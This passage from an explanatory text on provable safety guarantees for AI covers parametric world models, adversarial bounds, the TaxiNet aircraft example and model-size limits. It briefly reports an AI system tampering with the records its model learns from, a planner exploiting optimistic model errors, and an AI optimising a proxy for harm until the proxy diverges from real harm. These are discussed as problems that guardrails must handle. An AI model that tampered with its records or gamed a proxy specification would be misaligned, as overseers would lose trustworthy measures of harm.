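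An attacker can cause a much larger change. One who can trigger a disturbance every hour raises d to 1 and the yearly probability of harm to 0.084. If the attacker also finds disturbances that the controller always mishandles, only the backup can prevent harm, and harm within the year is practically certain. Measured frequencies can't be used to set a range here, because the attacker chooses the values. The model should instead treat these values as choices made by the environment, and the guarantee should hold for every choice.

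Watson and colleagues do this for lighting. They look for a condition on the aircraft's position that still holds after a bright or a dark period, provided no bad event has occurred. If each period then has a probability of at most ε of causing a bad event, k periods in any order cause one with probability at most

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

They prove this for ε = 0.01 when every period is bright, so the limit for ten periods is about 0.10. If an adversary can choose bright or dark each time, ε is 0.306 and the limit for ten periods is 0.97. The second limit is valid but nearly useless, and it covers only the two kinds of lighting in the data.

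The AI system can create a similar problem without an attacker. Wang and colleagues point out that a planner tends to choose actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. These choices can lead it to the situations where the model is most wrong, so a range based on the average error may be too small. Testing the model on situations the planner selects would give more relevant data.

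An AI system might also tamper with the records its model learns from. A theory that predicts actual harm and one that predicts recorded harm fit the data equally well until the first tampering. Bengio and colleagues show that for a small enough α, their method will very probably keep both theories on the list until then. If the theory of actual harm counts tampering as harmful, the guardrail has a basis for blocking the first attempt.

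### When the model is too large

Methods that construct provably correct policies need explicit, finite models, which Delgrange calls a major limitation. Parametric model checking has the same restriction. It soon mattered in the TaxiNet work, where Watson and colleagues tried PRISM's parametric mode to compute the probability of a bad event for every starting position. The computation took 7 seconds for one bright period but exceeded the default one-gigabyte memory limit for two. Sampling the parameters can handle larger models, but it gives only a PAC guarantee.

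Splitting the model into parts can reduce computing time. Watson and colleagues computed summaries of all the periods in about 80 seconds. For every starting position, each summary gives the probability of a bad event and the probability of each possible final position. Combining the summaries to cover a longer sequence of periods then takes very little time.

A model can also leave out most of the world. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the necessary detail depends on the specification and on where the AI system operates, so a taxiing aircraft does not need a model of the economy. But each simplification introduces error. For example, the TaxiNet model treats all positions within 1.6 metres of the line as the same, although the network may perform worse near the edge of that band. Parameters could account for this difference if someone measured it.

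Some critics argue that the world is too complex for any adequate model. Dalrymple and colleagues give three replies:

- A world model can include its own uncertainty, so the guarantee becomes weaker when the model is less reliable.
- An AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible.
- Every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

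The reply about dangerous plans is the least convincing. An AI system can succeed by watching what happens and correcting its course, which does not require a model that predicts one-in-ten-million failures. Making assumptions explicit is an advantage, but it does not make the resulting bound useful. If the engineer can honestly say only that c is between 0 and 0.1, she can guarantee only that the yearly probability of harm is at most about 0.0095, almost ten times the limit.

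### Which errors a parameter can express

The table shows how an analyst can represent different errors in a world model.

| Error | How to represent it |
|---|---|
| A probability has the wrong value | Widen the range of its parameter |
| Two failures can share a cause | Add a parameter for the joint failure, with a range above zero |
| A probability changes with time or history | Give each use its own parameter, with a range that covers every value it can take |
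| The model ignores a relevant condition | Add states for the condition, then parameters for their probabilities |
| People or attackers influence events | Let the environment choose between actions in an MDP |
| The specification leaves out a kind of harm | Change the specification |

Varying the parameters cannot correct a specification that measures the wrong thing. If the controller's specification counts only injuries, varying d, m, b and c will not show that the system also pollutes a river. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a convenient substitute for harm may match people's judgement in normal situations but stop matching it once an AI system optimises for it. The calculated probability can then stay below 0.001 while the harm people care about increases.
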